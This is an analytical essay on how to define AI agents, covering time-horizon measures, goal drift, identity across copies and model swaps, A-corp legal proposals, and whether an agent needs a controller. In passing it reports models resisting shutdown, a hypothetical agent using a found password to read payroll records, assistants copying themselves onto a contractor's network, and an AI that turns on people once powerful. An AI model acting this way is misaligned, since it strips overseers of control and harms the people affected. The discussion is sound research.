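Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. An agent can also run for longer than its time horizon. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from around that time, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The figures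 may describe different models, but both could be true of the same one, because the first measures how long the agent ran and the second measures task length.

METR doesn't count a series of separate short tasks as one long task. Solving 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could easily be divided among 1,000 people. For the same reason, 2,160 separate checks of an inbox are not an 18-hour task. Recovering the deposit can't be divided this way, because each step depends on the landlord's last reply. But a person might spend only an hour on it in total, spread over several weeks, so it would be roughly a one-hour task on METR's measure. The measure leaves out the time spent waiting, even though the agent needs notes and reminders because of the wait.

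Figures for total running time can be misleading too, because they don't show how long any one agent ran. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday, and its agents now do 5.7 of these per researcher per day. That is more than 45 hours of work every 24 hours, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four.

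### How far the trend carries over to real work

*Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025), METR's first paper on the measure, put the horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, although the tasks have changed.

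Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are larger gains in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes. This makes the early progress look less impressive, but it gives no reason to discount the recent progress, which has all been above 30 minutes.

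A greater concern is that agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise could come from researchers changing which tasks they gave to agents. If the company's tasks were like METR's, an agent with a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks should succeed at well over half of these shorter ones.

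They aren't alike, which probably explains much of the gap. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, and acknowledges that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The people it times know as little about each project as a new hire would, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace eight hours of work by someone who knows the project well. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. An agent that runs for months needs judgment too, for example to decide whether a third reminder would help or only annoy the landlord.

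Assessments of what agents can do over long periods also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If that figure also doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached nearly three hours by November. The report also said that leading systems had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. This is a problem with goal pursuit, which a time horizon measures only indirectly. But METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems, and no agent could do that without recovering from many errors. So the 27-hour figure is fairly good evidence that agents have also become better at recovering from errors.

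### Simple jobs over long runs

METR's longer tasks are also harder, so they can't show whether duration is a problem in itself. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to isolate duration in *Vending-Bench* by having language models operate a simulated vending machine, a long job made up of very simple sub-tasks. A run could exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agents' performance often deteriorated over such long runs.

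The tested models date from when METR's horizon was still under an hour, so the results provide little evidence of how well current agents would run a vending machine. But they do show that an agent that can do every step of a job may still be unable to keep doing the job.

Researchers have since made these simulations longer and more varied. *AutoVend* (October 2026) lists several. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in a related version several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. In other benchmarks, agents run a supermarket, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. AutoVend is also a benchmark, and measures how performance changes over time and with the size of the business.

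Such benchmarks judge an agent mainly by how much money the business ends up with, but *AutoVend* points out that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that adjusts its prices sensibly all year could finish with the same balance as one that has a lucky first month and then does nothing, even though only the first kept pursuing its goal. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a record of what each agent did.

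Some recent evidence also comes from real work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring is the most like the mailbox assistant's job, since it mostly consists of watching for something that needs attention. Agents now seem fairly good at it, although a success rate per task doesn't show how long they can keep doing it.

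### Goal drift

An agent may also keep working but gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift* and define it as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when the environment contains competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. For example, an agent might start collecting photographs of the apartment to support its claim for the deposit, and still be collecting them weeks later without having written to the landlord.

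Drift is hard to observe if one action can serve two goals, so Arike and colleagues built an environment in which different goals required mutually exclusive actions. Each choice therefore showed which goal the agent was following. They measured drift over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents they tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when something in the environment pushed them toward another goal. The experiments suggested that one cause was the agents' growing tendency to continue patterns in their context as it lengthened, which would lead an agent that had long been doing one thing to keep doing it.

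Research on the problem has continued since these 2025 results. *Inherited Goal Drift: Contextual Pressure Can Undermine Agentic Goals* appeared in March 2026, and its researchers thank Arike for making the original code public.

If a growing context is part of the cause, the agent that wakes every hour may have an advantage. Its harness can start each waking with a fresh context and the user's original instruction, so the agent has no long history to imitate. But it still needs its notes, and if it is allowed to rewrite them, a mistake can pass from one waking to the next. A note such as "keep collecting photographs" would have the same effect at the 2,000th waking as at the second.

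An agent that drifts from its user's goal still acts over time, because its earlier actions and notes continue to shape what it does. A definition that required steady pursuit of the original goal would exclude agents that malfunction in this way, which are among those that users and safety researchers most need to track. It is better to measure goal pursuit in agents than to make it part of the definition.

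## What makes it the same agent later

Suppose halfway through its 90 days, the agent pursuing a deposit moves from its user's laptop to a rented server, and its owner replaces its language model with a newer one. The next day the landlord gets a reminder that mentions the earlier emails. Did the same agent send the reminder and the emails, or did a second agent take over the first one's notes? If acting over time means that an agent's earlier actions affect its later ones, something has to make it the same agent throughout.

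"The same" can mean the same in kind or the same individual. Two new cars of one model are the same only in kind, while a repainted car is still the same individual even though it looks different. The two senses are easy to confuse with software because a perfect copy matches the original in every respect but is still a second individual.

### Five candidates

An agent might remain the same agent for as long as it keeps the same model weights (the numbers that training produces), the same running instance of the program, the same harness and stored memory, the same character or goals, or the same entry in a register. People routinely copy software, merge two versions of it and replace its model, and each of these criteria creates a problem in at least one of those cases.

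| What lasts | If someone copies it | If someone merges two versions | If someone replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Both copies are one agent, even if they work for rivals | Blended weights match neither original | The agent ends, even if its notes and tasks carry on |
| Running instance | There are two agents, even with identical memories | At least one agent ends | The agent usually ends, as it does at every restart |
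| Harness and memory | Both copies have an equal claim to be the original | The notes may contradict each other | The agent survives, however differently it behaves |
| Character or goals | Both copies are one agent until their goals diverge | It is unclear whose goals survive | The agent survives only if the new model acts on the same goals |
| Registered identity | Two systems share one name | Someone must decide which entry to keep | The agent survives, whatever it now does |

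Weights are easy to check, but everyone who uses a popular model runs the same ones, so by that test the mailbox assistant and a stranger's coding agent could be the same agent. If the running instance defined the agent, an agent that restarts every hour would be a new agent each time. Hardware doesn't help either, because one conversation with a language model can move between chips on several continents, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out.

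The choice of what counts as the same agent already matters to AI companies. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues argue that this will have the desired effect only if the goals belong to the weights. If they belong to a single conversation, saving the weights does not preserve the agent that resists. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that a computer held their only copy. They take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the models may simply have responded to a more dramatic prompt.

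Defining an agent's identity by its goals is awkward because goal drift alone could then make it a different agent, even if nobody changed the software. Goals can also refer to the agent that has them. Two copies that each want a deposit recovered can cooperate, but they are rivals if each wants to be the one that recovers it.

Identifying an agent by its harness and memory fits "over time" best, because earlier decisions affect later ones mainly through stored notes. But this criterion needs a way to handle copies.

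### Identity, memory and code

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, offer one. In their September 2026 proposal, a persistent agent consists of three things:

- *I*, an identity record, with the agent's name, relationships and values;
- *M*, its private memory, including unfinished tasks;
- *B*, its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies.

The model, the harness, the host computer and the chat accounts are all replaceable. The harness here means a program such as OpenAI's Codex. Engineers often count the agent's own prompts and rules as part of the harness too, but here they belong to the agent's body.

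The three parts may change as long as their versions form a traceable line. In a pure migration, *I* and *B* stay at the same version, and *M* may change only by adding to its earlier contents. An owner can revise the code or the identity record through an authorized step, which produces a new version of the same agent.

To deal with copies, Zhao and Zhao add a condition about authority. Two servers with the same folder have the same name and memories, but only one of them may continue as the agent. A migration therefore goes as follows:

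1. The old system stops taking work, and a counter goes up so that the software rejects anything still running under the old number.
2. The software saves a checkpoint of the identity, memory, code version and pending tasks.
3. It checks that the saved files are intact and that the new system can do what the tasks require.
4. It connects the new model, accounts and passwords.
5. It loads the saved state and opens fresh sessions.
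6. After a final check, the new system takes the next authority number and resumes the tasks.

A copy made outside this procedure is either a replica or, if someone governs it separately, a descendant with its own identity.

Zhao and Zhao tested the design with their own software, Enoch. One established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex with an OpenAI model to Claude Code with an Anthropic one, and finally from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks survived. In a separate study, five small tasks that moved from Codex to a system called Muse and back all succeeded at the first attempt, as did five matched tasks that never moved. In another run, the researchers killed the program handling the task before it got a reply. The system recovered the checkpoint, rejected a reply to the old request and completed the task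 once.

These results show that records can survive a move, but not that the agent behaves the same way afterwards, as Zhao and Zhao acknowledge. The tasks in the Muse study were simple sums, and a human operator relayed the messages to Muse.

No change in behavior could refute the proposal, because Zhao and Zhao define continuity by records and authority. But behavior could show that the definition is a poor guide. Researchers could swap only the model while keeping the identity record, memory and body, then keep the model and swap everything else. If conduct, such as whether the agent sent its user's bank details to a landlord, mostly followed the model, people who relied on the agent would have good reason to treat a new model as a new agent. The move to Claude changed the model and the harness together, so it can't show which one conduct follows. Zhao and Zhao call for studies that separate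 the two.

Users may also disagree with the records. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes whether a technical system continues from whether its user still perceives the same agent. If an update changes a companion's manner, its user could reasonably feel that they had lost the companion, even if every file survived.

Two further cases are difficult for the proposal. If both copies work for a week and the user then wants a single agent with both sets of memories, the rules do not say how to combine them, a question Zhao and Zhao leave open. If a thief takes a copy along with working passwords, outside services such as Slack will not check the authority number. The thief's copy would not be the authorized agent, but an investigator would want to know that it had the same memories and much the same habits.

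The authority condition also brings back a controller, which the definition under examination deliberately leaves out. It seems possible to drop that condition and keep the line of versions. Copying an agent would then produce two agents with a shared past, and which of them may use the bank account would be a separate question.

### Small steps and a long way

Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose ways to measure how much an agent has changed. They break a description of the agent into *k* ingredients that software can check, such as its role or a privacy rule. An ingredient is *active* only if it is present in a way that can affect the model's next output, so a rule that sits unread in a file doesn't count. If *F*(*s*) is the set of ingredients active in state *s*, the distance between two states is

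*d*(*s*, *s*′) = |*F*(*s*) △ *F*(*s*′)| / *k*,

where △ picks out the ingredients that are active in one state but not the other. Two of their measures use this distance:

- *Identifiability* is 1 if the agent's distance from a chosen reference state is no more than a threshold δ, and 0 otherwise.
- *Stepwise continuity* is *C* = 1 − *d*, where *d* is the distance between one state and the next. It can be averaged over many steps.

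Suppose an agent has 20 ingredients, all active at the start, and one switches off at each step. Each step moves the agent a distance of 1/20 = 0.05, so continuity is 0.95 at every step, and so is the average over ten steps. But after ten steps, ten ingredients are off, and the agent is 10/20 = 0.5 from where it began. With a threshold of 0.2, it still passes after four steps, when the distance is exactly 0.2, and fails from the fifth step on, even though continuity is still 0.95.

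If a single ingredient instead switches off and on repeatedly, average continuity is still 0.95, but after ten steps the agent is exactly where it started. The average therefore gives only an upper limit on the total change, here 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. After 20 such steps the limit reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so for an agent that wakes every hour, it would no longer rule out any amount of change by the end of the first day.

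This is the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until no original plank remains. People who think gradual change preserves identity care more about continuity, and people who need the agent to keep doing a particular job care more about identifiability. It makes sense to report both, and to update the reference state when an owner changes the agent on purpose.

Neither measure works for counting agents, since an exact copy is at distance 0 from the original. Replacing the model could also leave both scores unchanged, because Perrier and Bennett's states consist of the context, the memory, some policy settings and any retrieved documents, but not the weights.

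Their other main point is that the ingredients of an agent's identity can each be active at some time without ever all being active together. Suppose the goal of recovering the deposit is active at one step and the rule against sharing bank details at the next. The agent could recite both when asked and still send the details. *Weak persistence* is the share of time windows in which every ingredient is active at some step, and *strong persistence* is the share in which they are all active at the same step. In this example, weak persistence could be 1 and strong persistence 0. Perrier and Bennett also prove that giving an agent document retrieval can lower strong persistence, because long documents may push part of its identity out of the limited context. The paper is purely theoretical, so it leaves open how often this happens in practice.

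### Agents that forget their names

*Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. It used some of the same names for different measures. Continuity meant recalling something from earlier in the session, such as an assigned ID number, and identifiability meant how often fresh copies of an agent gave the expected name and role.

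The main results cover five experiments, and every score was 0 or 1. Identifiability scored 0 in all five. Consistency across rephrased questions scored 1 in four experiments, continuity and persistence each did so in three, and recovery after a disturbance did so in only one. Perrier and Bennett note that a less strict matching rule might have found more identifiability.

The agents also had to choose tools for multi-stage plans while another model inserted distracting text. Agents with retrieval memory chose and described their tools less well than agents without it, although both groups had perfect persistence scores. Some agents planned well even though they scored 0 for identifiability. What an agent said about itself was therefore a poor predictor of what it could do, which matters if an agent is defined by its conduct. But this evidence comes from one weak model, which also wrote the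 agents' profiles and scored their plans.

Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied one agent, Ada, a research collaborator that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Ada's identity comes from a 4,200-token document, the Card, which sets out its values and voice and gives sample responses. Tanner put seven questions to the model with and without the Card, and compared the first ten tokens of the answers. Asked 200 times for a status update, Ada began its answer in 55 different ways, while the model without the Card always began the same way. On two of the seven questions, no opening appeared both with and without the Card.

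The same model produced very different behavior, which is further evidence against identifying an agent with its weights. But this doesn't show that Ada stays the same, because an agent could have 55 openings today and a different 55 next month.

Tanner also looked for drift by filling Ada's context with up to about 259,000 tokens of bureaucratic text, and the differences between its answers to different questions shrank slightly. That text was one passage repeated, and varied filler produced no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens, so Tanner now attributes the effect to the repetition. In a separate test, ten turns of sycophantic pressure suppressed Ada's characteristic answers, and inserting the Card again did not restore them. Tanner did not compare the Card with other kinds of insertion, so the failure may not be due to the Card. Tanner also rated the quality of the answers personally,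 and Ada contributed to the research, so independent replication would be especially useful.

### Which AI did it?

Courts can't wait for these measures to improve. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. It is unclear how many AI actors there were.

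Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a responsible human, while *thick identity* picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They argue that thin identity is not enough, because people can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do. Similarly, if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart.

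Punishment deters only if it reaches the right target. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and the law has to treat them as one agent. So how we should count agents depends on how their goals are related, which is very hard to observe in AI systems that copy themselves and work in swarms.

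Their solution is the *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities and would normally risk only their investment. A managing AI would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, for example to spend up to $100. A bank could check each permission against a public registry without knowing how many AIs were involved. Any action taken with a valid permission would legally be the A-corp's own, so investigators could trace it to the company and its owners.

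That would provide thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. AIs need resources to pursue almost any goal. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary of the proposal, calls computing power the most critical. An AI that manages an A-corp therefore has reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own. If one copy of a model is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen, the first might let the second look up taxis but not spend money. A-corps that shared control carelessly would run out of money and disappear, and the survivors would tend to act like single agents.

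### Objections to the A-corp

One objection is that penalties can't influence AIs because AIs have no fears or desires. Arbel and colleagues reply that AIs need only behave as if they pursue goals and adjust when an option becomes worse for those goals. This seems right, but the proposal then depends on how reliably AIs respond to legal penalties, and goal drift would weaken their response.

Another objection is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful, and then turn on people. The reply is that A-corps would hold their resources where courts could see and seize them, that lawful trade would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to stop a rogue one. These safeguards help most against an AI that courts can still overpower, but people worry most about an AI that courts can't.

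A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues answer that someone will receive the gains from automation even without A-corps, perhaps a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Redistribution depends on people keeping political power while they lose economic power, which critics doubt will happen.

*One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) describes how Argentina's president, Javier Milei, offered a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would run and that would not need human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it. This problem applies to A-corps too, even though they have human owners. The threat of losing everything is supposed to deter an A-corp from misconduct, but a further fine won't deter it if it already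 expects to lose everything.

People might also use a legally responsible AI to avoid responsibility themselves, though the legal scholar Waltermann considers this worry a misconception. Under the A-corp proposal, owners could lose their investment, and courts could hold them personally liable if they had used the company to conceal fraud or given it too little money to cover the harm it might do. Limited liability would still leave some victims without full compensation, and Arbel and colleagues are open to dropping it if experience shows that owners should pay more.

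Others doubt that a new legal person is necessary. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, wants AI agents to have legal duties without being legal persons. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) objects that bare personhood supplies no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity. It instead proposes registration, identification, proof of financial responsibility and powers of suspension, as for aircraft and ships. The A-corp combines personhood with assets and named owners, so the two proposals are more similar than they look. The main difference is that registration would identify a responsible human without requiring people or markets to work out which AIs form a single agent.

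## Whether a controller belongs in the definition

Proposals to register AI agents usually assume that a person or organization stands behind each one, but the definition examined here does not. Whether it should assume a controller depends partly on what a controller is, and people use that word for at least four different things.

### Authority, off switches and steering software

In the sense used so far, the mailbox assistant's *controller* is its user, who has authority over what it does. If the user tells it to stop reading work email, it ought to stop.

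Having authority over an agent is different from being able to shut it down. A company that sells the assistant as a service can shut it down at any time but has no right to decide which of a customer's messages are urgent.

Engineers also use "controller" and similar words for software that steers other software. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes an orchestration layer that routes work to agents, a "control tower" that lets staff observe the system, and a "supervisor agent" that pauses work until someone approves it. Li and colleagues, in their definition of agents, call the language model itself a "cognitive controller". Such software can stop an agent from acting, but it has only the authority that people gave it. For example, a supervisor agent might wait indefinitely if the only person who could approve a payment has died.

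Privacy law gives "controller" another meaning. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a *data controller* is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A clinic that uses an agent to sort patients' messages is normally the data controller, even if another company built the agent and runs it. But the regulation exempts purely private activities, so someone who uses an assistant only for personal email can have full authority over it without being a data controller.

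The dispute about the definition is mainly about authority. The off switch becomes important when nobody has authority any more.

### Requiring a controller or leaving it out

Some definitions require a controller. IBM's definition from the 1990s covers software that carries out operations "on behalf of a user or another program" and uses some knowledge of the user's goals or desires. Franklin and Graesser, who quote the definition, take this to mean acting for another "with authority granted by the other". The words "or another program" weaken the requirement. If a calendar program requests the day's invitations from the mailbox assistant, the assistant is acting on behalf of another program, even if that program isn't acting for anyone.

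The Digital Transformation Agency defines an AI agent as software that perceives inputs, keeps an internal state, and selects and executes actions to achieve defined goals "within assigned permissions and constraints". It adds that agents operate within defined governance, oversight and control mechanisms. Unlike IBM's, this definition doesn't mention anyone the agent acts for. But someone must have assigned the permissions, so the definition presupposes a controller, at least at the start.

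Taken literally, the Australian wording excludes any agent that acts outside its assigned permissions. If an agent found a password in a shared folder and used it to open payroll records it was not allowed to read, it would stop counting as an agent just when its department most needed to know what it was doing. The agency presumably means only that designers should give agents limits. Its guidance also describes software that monitors for unsafe actions, which would be pointless if agents always kept to their limits.

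Other definitions are neutral about controllers. Franklin and Graesser let a designer set an agent's agenda but don't require anyone to keep authority over the agent afterwards. They say that a human can pull the plug on some agents "but not always", and that a user may be unable to call back an agent that moves around the internet. Their classification of software agents even includes computer viruses. (An ordinary virus has no AI component, so it isn't an AI agent in the sense examined here.)

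*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly neutral definition. It counts as an agent any system that uses AI to select and take actions toward a goal without a human approving each one, including a system created by another agent. The paper's main proposal is to tie every agent to an identified legal person, but it evidently treats that tie as something the law should create, not as part of what an agent is.

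A third group of researchers uses the lack of a controller to pick out a particular kind of agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain its own operation without ongoing human participation, and ask what risks such systems might bring. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of design fiction, call agents "feral" when they no longer have a principal, and ask whether a rule could keep every agent attached to a human owner. Both papers need a definition of "agent" that leaves open whether an agent has a controller, because "feral agent" would be a contradiction in terms if every agent had one by definition.

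### Ferreira's two questions

The most detailed account of this third kind is Ferreira's, which separates the question of whether the system is an agent from the question of whether anyone holds a mandate over it.

An agent must have all five functions described earlier (perception, intent, a capacity to weigh what matters, constraint and feedback), but it may have some only in part. Weighing what matters is often the hardest requirement to meet. The system must draw on something beyond its current input, such as a memory or a prediction of what an action would cause, and it must judge *how much* the situation matters, not just test a fixed rule. A thermostat fails because it only compares the temperature with a stored number. A chatbot without memory may refuse a harmful request or ask a sensible question, but it also fails because it judges each conversation in isolation.

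The same chatbot barely qualifies as an agent if it can remember earlier conversations and weighs what a tool would do before using it, even though it still acts only when someone prompts it. So a single partial score can decide whether a system is an agent. Ferreira recommends marking such borderline cases and accepts that different assessors may score the same system differently.

A *mandate* is a record of what a system may do on a principal's behalf. It must come from the principal's own act of authorization, it must be the source of what the system does on the principal's behalf, and the principal must be able to revoke it. A thermostat setting of 20°C is a minimal mandate, because the person who sets it gives the thermostat a task and can change or cancel that task at will. But a setting that only tunes a service is not a mandate if the service's behavior comes from its designer's aims.

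The two questions give four possible results:

| | Someone holds a mandate | Nobody holds a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the minimum for an agent | *Delegated agent*, such as a coding agent working for a developer | *Autonomous agent*, such as a program that learns a game by playing against itself |
| Falls short of the minimum | *Delegated system*, such as a thermostat | *Unmandated system*, such as help software that guesses what people want, with no assigned task and no limits on its choices |

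"Autonomous" has an unusual meaning in this taxonomy. The coding agent that works alone for six hours is autonomous in the basic sense, but here it counts as delegated because a developer gave it the job and can withdraw the job.

The same applies to a self-driving car. Suppose the car's owner sets the destination, rides in the back and can override the trip. The car steers, brakes and finds its way without help, but the owner keeps authority over where it goes, so the car is a delegated agent. This authority makes the owner the principal, whether or not they are inside the car. In a driverless taxi, the passenger who chooses the destination and can change it is plausibly the principal for that trip, even though a company owns the car. A child whose parents have sent for the taxi may have no authority over the trip.

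Ferreira counts a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous because it plays on nobody's behalf. This holds even if people gave it the goal of winning, since nobody keeps authority over how it pursues that goal.

This example is less clear than it looks. Researchers who train such a program can often change its rewards, and Ferreira also says that an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to revoke or override them is a principal. By that standard, many game-playing programs in laboratories would be delegated. If setting a thermostat to 20°C creates a mandate, then specifying that a win is worth one point seems to create one too. One answer is that the person with the thermostat wants a warm room, whereas nobody needs the program to win any particular game for them. That seems right for a pure experiment, but less so for a program that a company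 is training to sell. One can't tell whether an agent is autonomous in this sense from its software alone.

### Four roles

Ferreira also distinguishes four roles that "controller" tends to run together. Suppose a company runs the mailbox assistant as a service for a customer.

- The *owner* is the party to which the agent currently belongs. It keeps the agent running, directly or through an operator, and can suspend it or shut it down. Here, the owner is the company.
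- The *principal* is the party on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom it is answerable. This is the customer.
- The *user* is the principal when the principal is an individual, so the customer is also the user.
- The *delegator* is whoever assigns a particular task. If the customer's travel-booking agent asks the assistant to find a hotel confirmation, the booking agent is the delegator of that task, but the customer is still the principal.

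The customer can revoke the mandate, which ends the assistant's permission to act for them, although the software could still be running. The company can shut the assistant down, whatever the mandate allowed.

Responsibility also depends on these roles. While a mandate is in force, it makes the principal responsible for what the agent does. When there is no mandate, the current owner is responsible. For this reason, Ferreira wants every agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner with an off switch that the agent cannot bypass. This is a requirement for deploying agents responsibly, but a system without an owner can still meet the minimum for being an agent.

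### An assistant that outlives its user

Suppose the mailbox assistant's user personally owns it and dies on a Tuesday night. Nobody else knows about the assistant, and its server stays on. At three o'clock on Wednesday, the model reads its checklist, finds an overdue invoice and sends an alert to a phone that nobody will answer. Is the assistant still an agent?

IBM's definition suggests that an assistant whose user has died isn't an agent, since it no longer has a user to act for. But this depends on how we read "on behalf of". The assistant still has a stored representation of what its user wanted, and people sometimes act on behalf of the dead. An executor, for example, acts for a dead person's estate, although a court can usually remove an executor who behaves badly, and no one is watching the assistant.

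Under the Australian definition, the assistant may well still be an agent, because its permissions are still the ones its user assigned. The definition excludes it only if the required governance and oversight must involve someone who is alive and paying attention. Even definitions that presuppose a controller can therefore lead to different conclusions about this case, because IBM's depends on a relationship and the Australian one depends mostly on limits that someone set earlier.

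Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the assistant remains an agent after the user dies, because it still senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of the same agenda.

Ferreira doesn't discuss the death of a principal, but the definitions imply that the assistant remains an agent, because it still meets the minimum. However, its principal can no longer revoke the mandate. Unless an heir or executor takes over that authority, the mandate lapses and the assistant changes from a delegated agent to an autonomous one.

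On Ferreira's account, an agent translates its mandate into intentions, rules about what it may do, and a profile of what matters. For instance, "Take care of my travel" might become a standing intention to book trips, a spending limit and a preference for punctuality. The user's death ends the mandate but doesn't erase any of these, so the assistant can go on behaving as before.

After Tuesday, however, there may be nobody left with the authority that Ferreira's account requires for an instruction. If the user's sister writes to ask the assistant to stop, her message is only evidence for it to weigh. The distinction between principals and owners is useful here because the user's property normally passes to the estate, so an executor who finds the server can shut the assistant down without becoming the person it works for.

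Some people might want an agent to act after their death. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes a fictional future in which a person signs an "agentic will" and an AI agent starts acting as their executor once others have verified the death. IBM's "on behalf of" fits this case much better than that of the mailbox assistant, whose user never authorized it to act after their death.

### Whether "agent" names a relationship

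The simplest argument that the assistant is still an agent is that its conduct hasn't changed. Someone who compared its logs from Tuesday and Wednesday would find no sign of the user's death, and a supplier who got an email from it on Wednesday couldn't tell either. If an agent needed a living controller, the assistant would stop being an agent when the user died and become one again if an executor took it over three weeks later, although no one had touched the software.

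If "agent" names a relationship with someone answerable, a system can stop being an agent when that person dies, even if its conduct doesn't change. Many ordinary words work this way. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, even if she is on another continent and hasn't heard the news. An employee stops being one when the company that employs them ceases to exist. To argue that the system must still be an agent because its conduct hasn't changed is to assume that "agent" names a kind of conduct, which is the point in dispute.

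There are good reasons to think that the word "agent" names a relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that in law a principal must remain able to assess the agent's performance, instruct it and end the relationship, which a dead principal cannot do. A supplier who hears from someone's agent will also assume that a person sent it and will answer for what it does, so the word is misleading if there is no such person. Lawyers have long worried about loose uses of the word. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a British judge, Lord Herschell, who complained in 1897 that "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'".

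But it is hard to say which relationship an AI agent must have. It can't be the full legal relationship, which also requires the agent to agree to act under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software gives no such agreement. By that standard, the mailbox assistant wasn't an agent on Tuesday morning either, so the user's death can't be what stopped it from being one.

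Requiring a looser relationship has a different problem. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal to identify an AI agent's principal by looking at who is involved in its actions, who has supervisory power and who can directly control it. This seems a sensible way to find the responsible person, but involvement and supervision come in degrees. Someone who sets up an assistant and forgets about it for two years is hardly involved. If being an agent depended on such a relationship, the assistant would become less of an agent the longer its user ignored it, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term.

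The comparison with the widow suggests a better solution. When her husband dies, she stops being a wife but is still a woman. Likewise, the assistant stops being *its user's* agent on Tuesday night but is still an agent. "Her agent" implies a relationship that "an agent" need not, so anyone writing to the supplier about the assistant can call it "an agent" without being misleading, but should avoid "her agent".

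### Asking separately who answers for it

On this view, what a thing is and who answers for it are separate questions. Blycha and colleagues note that the technical definition of an AI agent doesn't require it to be a legal person or to have legal authority to act. They separately list questions the law must be able to answer about every act of an AI agent, including whom the agent acts for, whether that person has authority to do the act, and who is liable for any harm.

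Each of these questions assumes that an AI agent has done something. The assistant was acting for its user if it sent an alert on Tuesday afternoon, but it may have been acting for nobody if it sent one on Wednesday. An investigator needs to know this, but might never ask if the assistant no longer counted as an agent.

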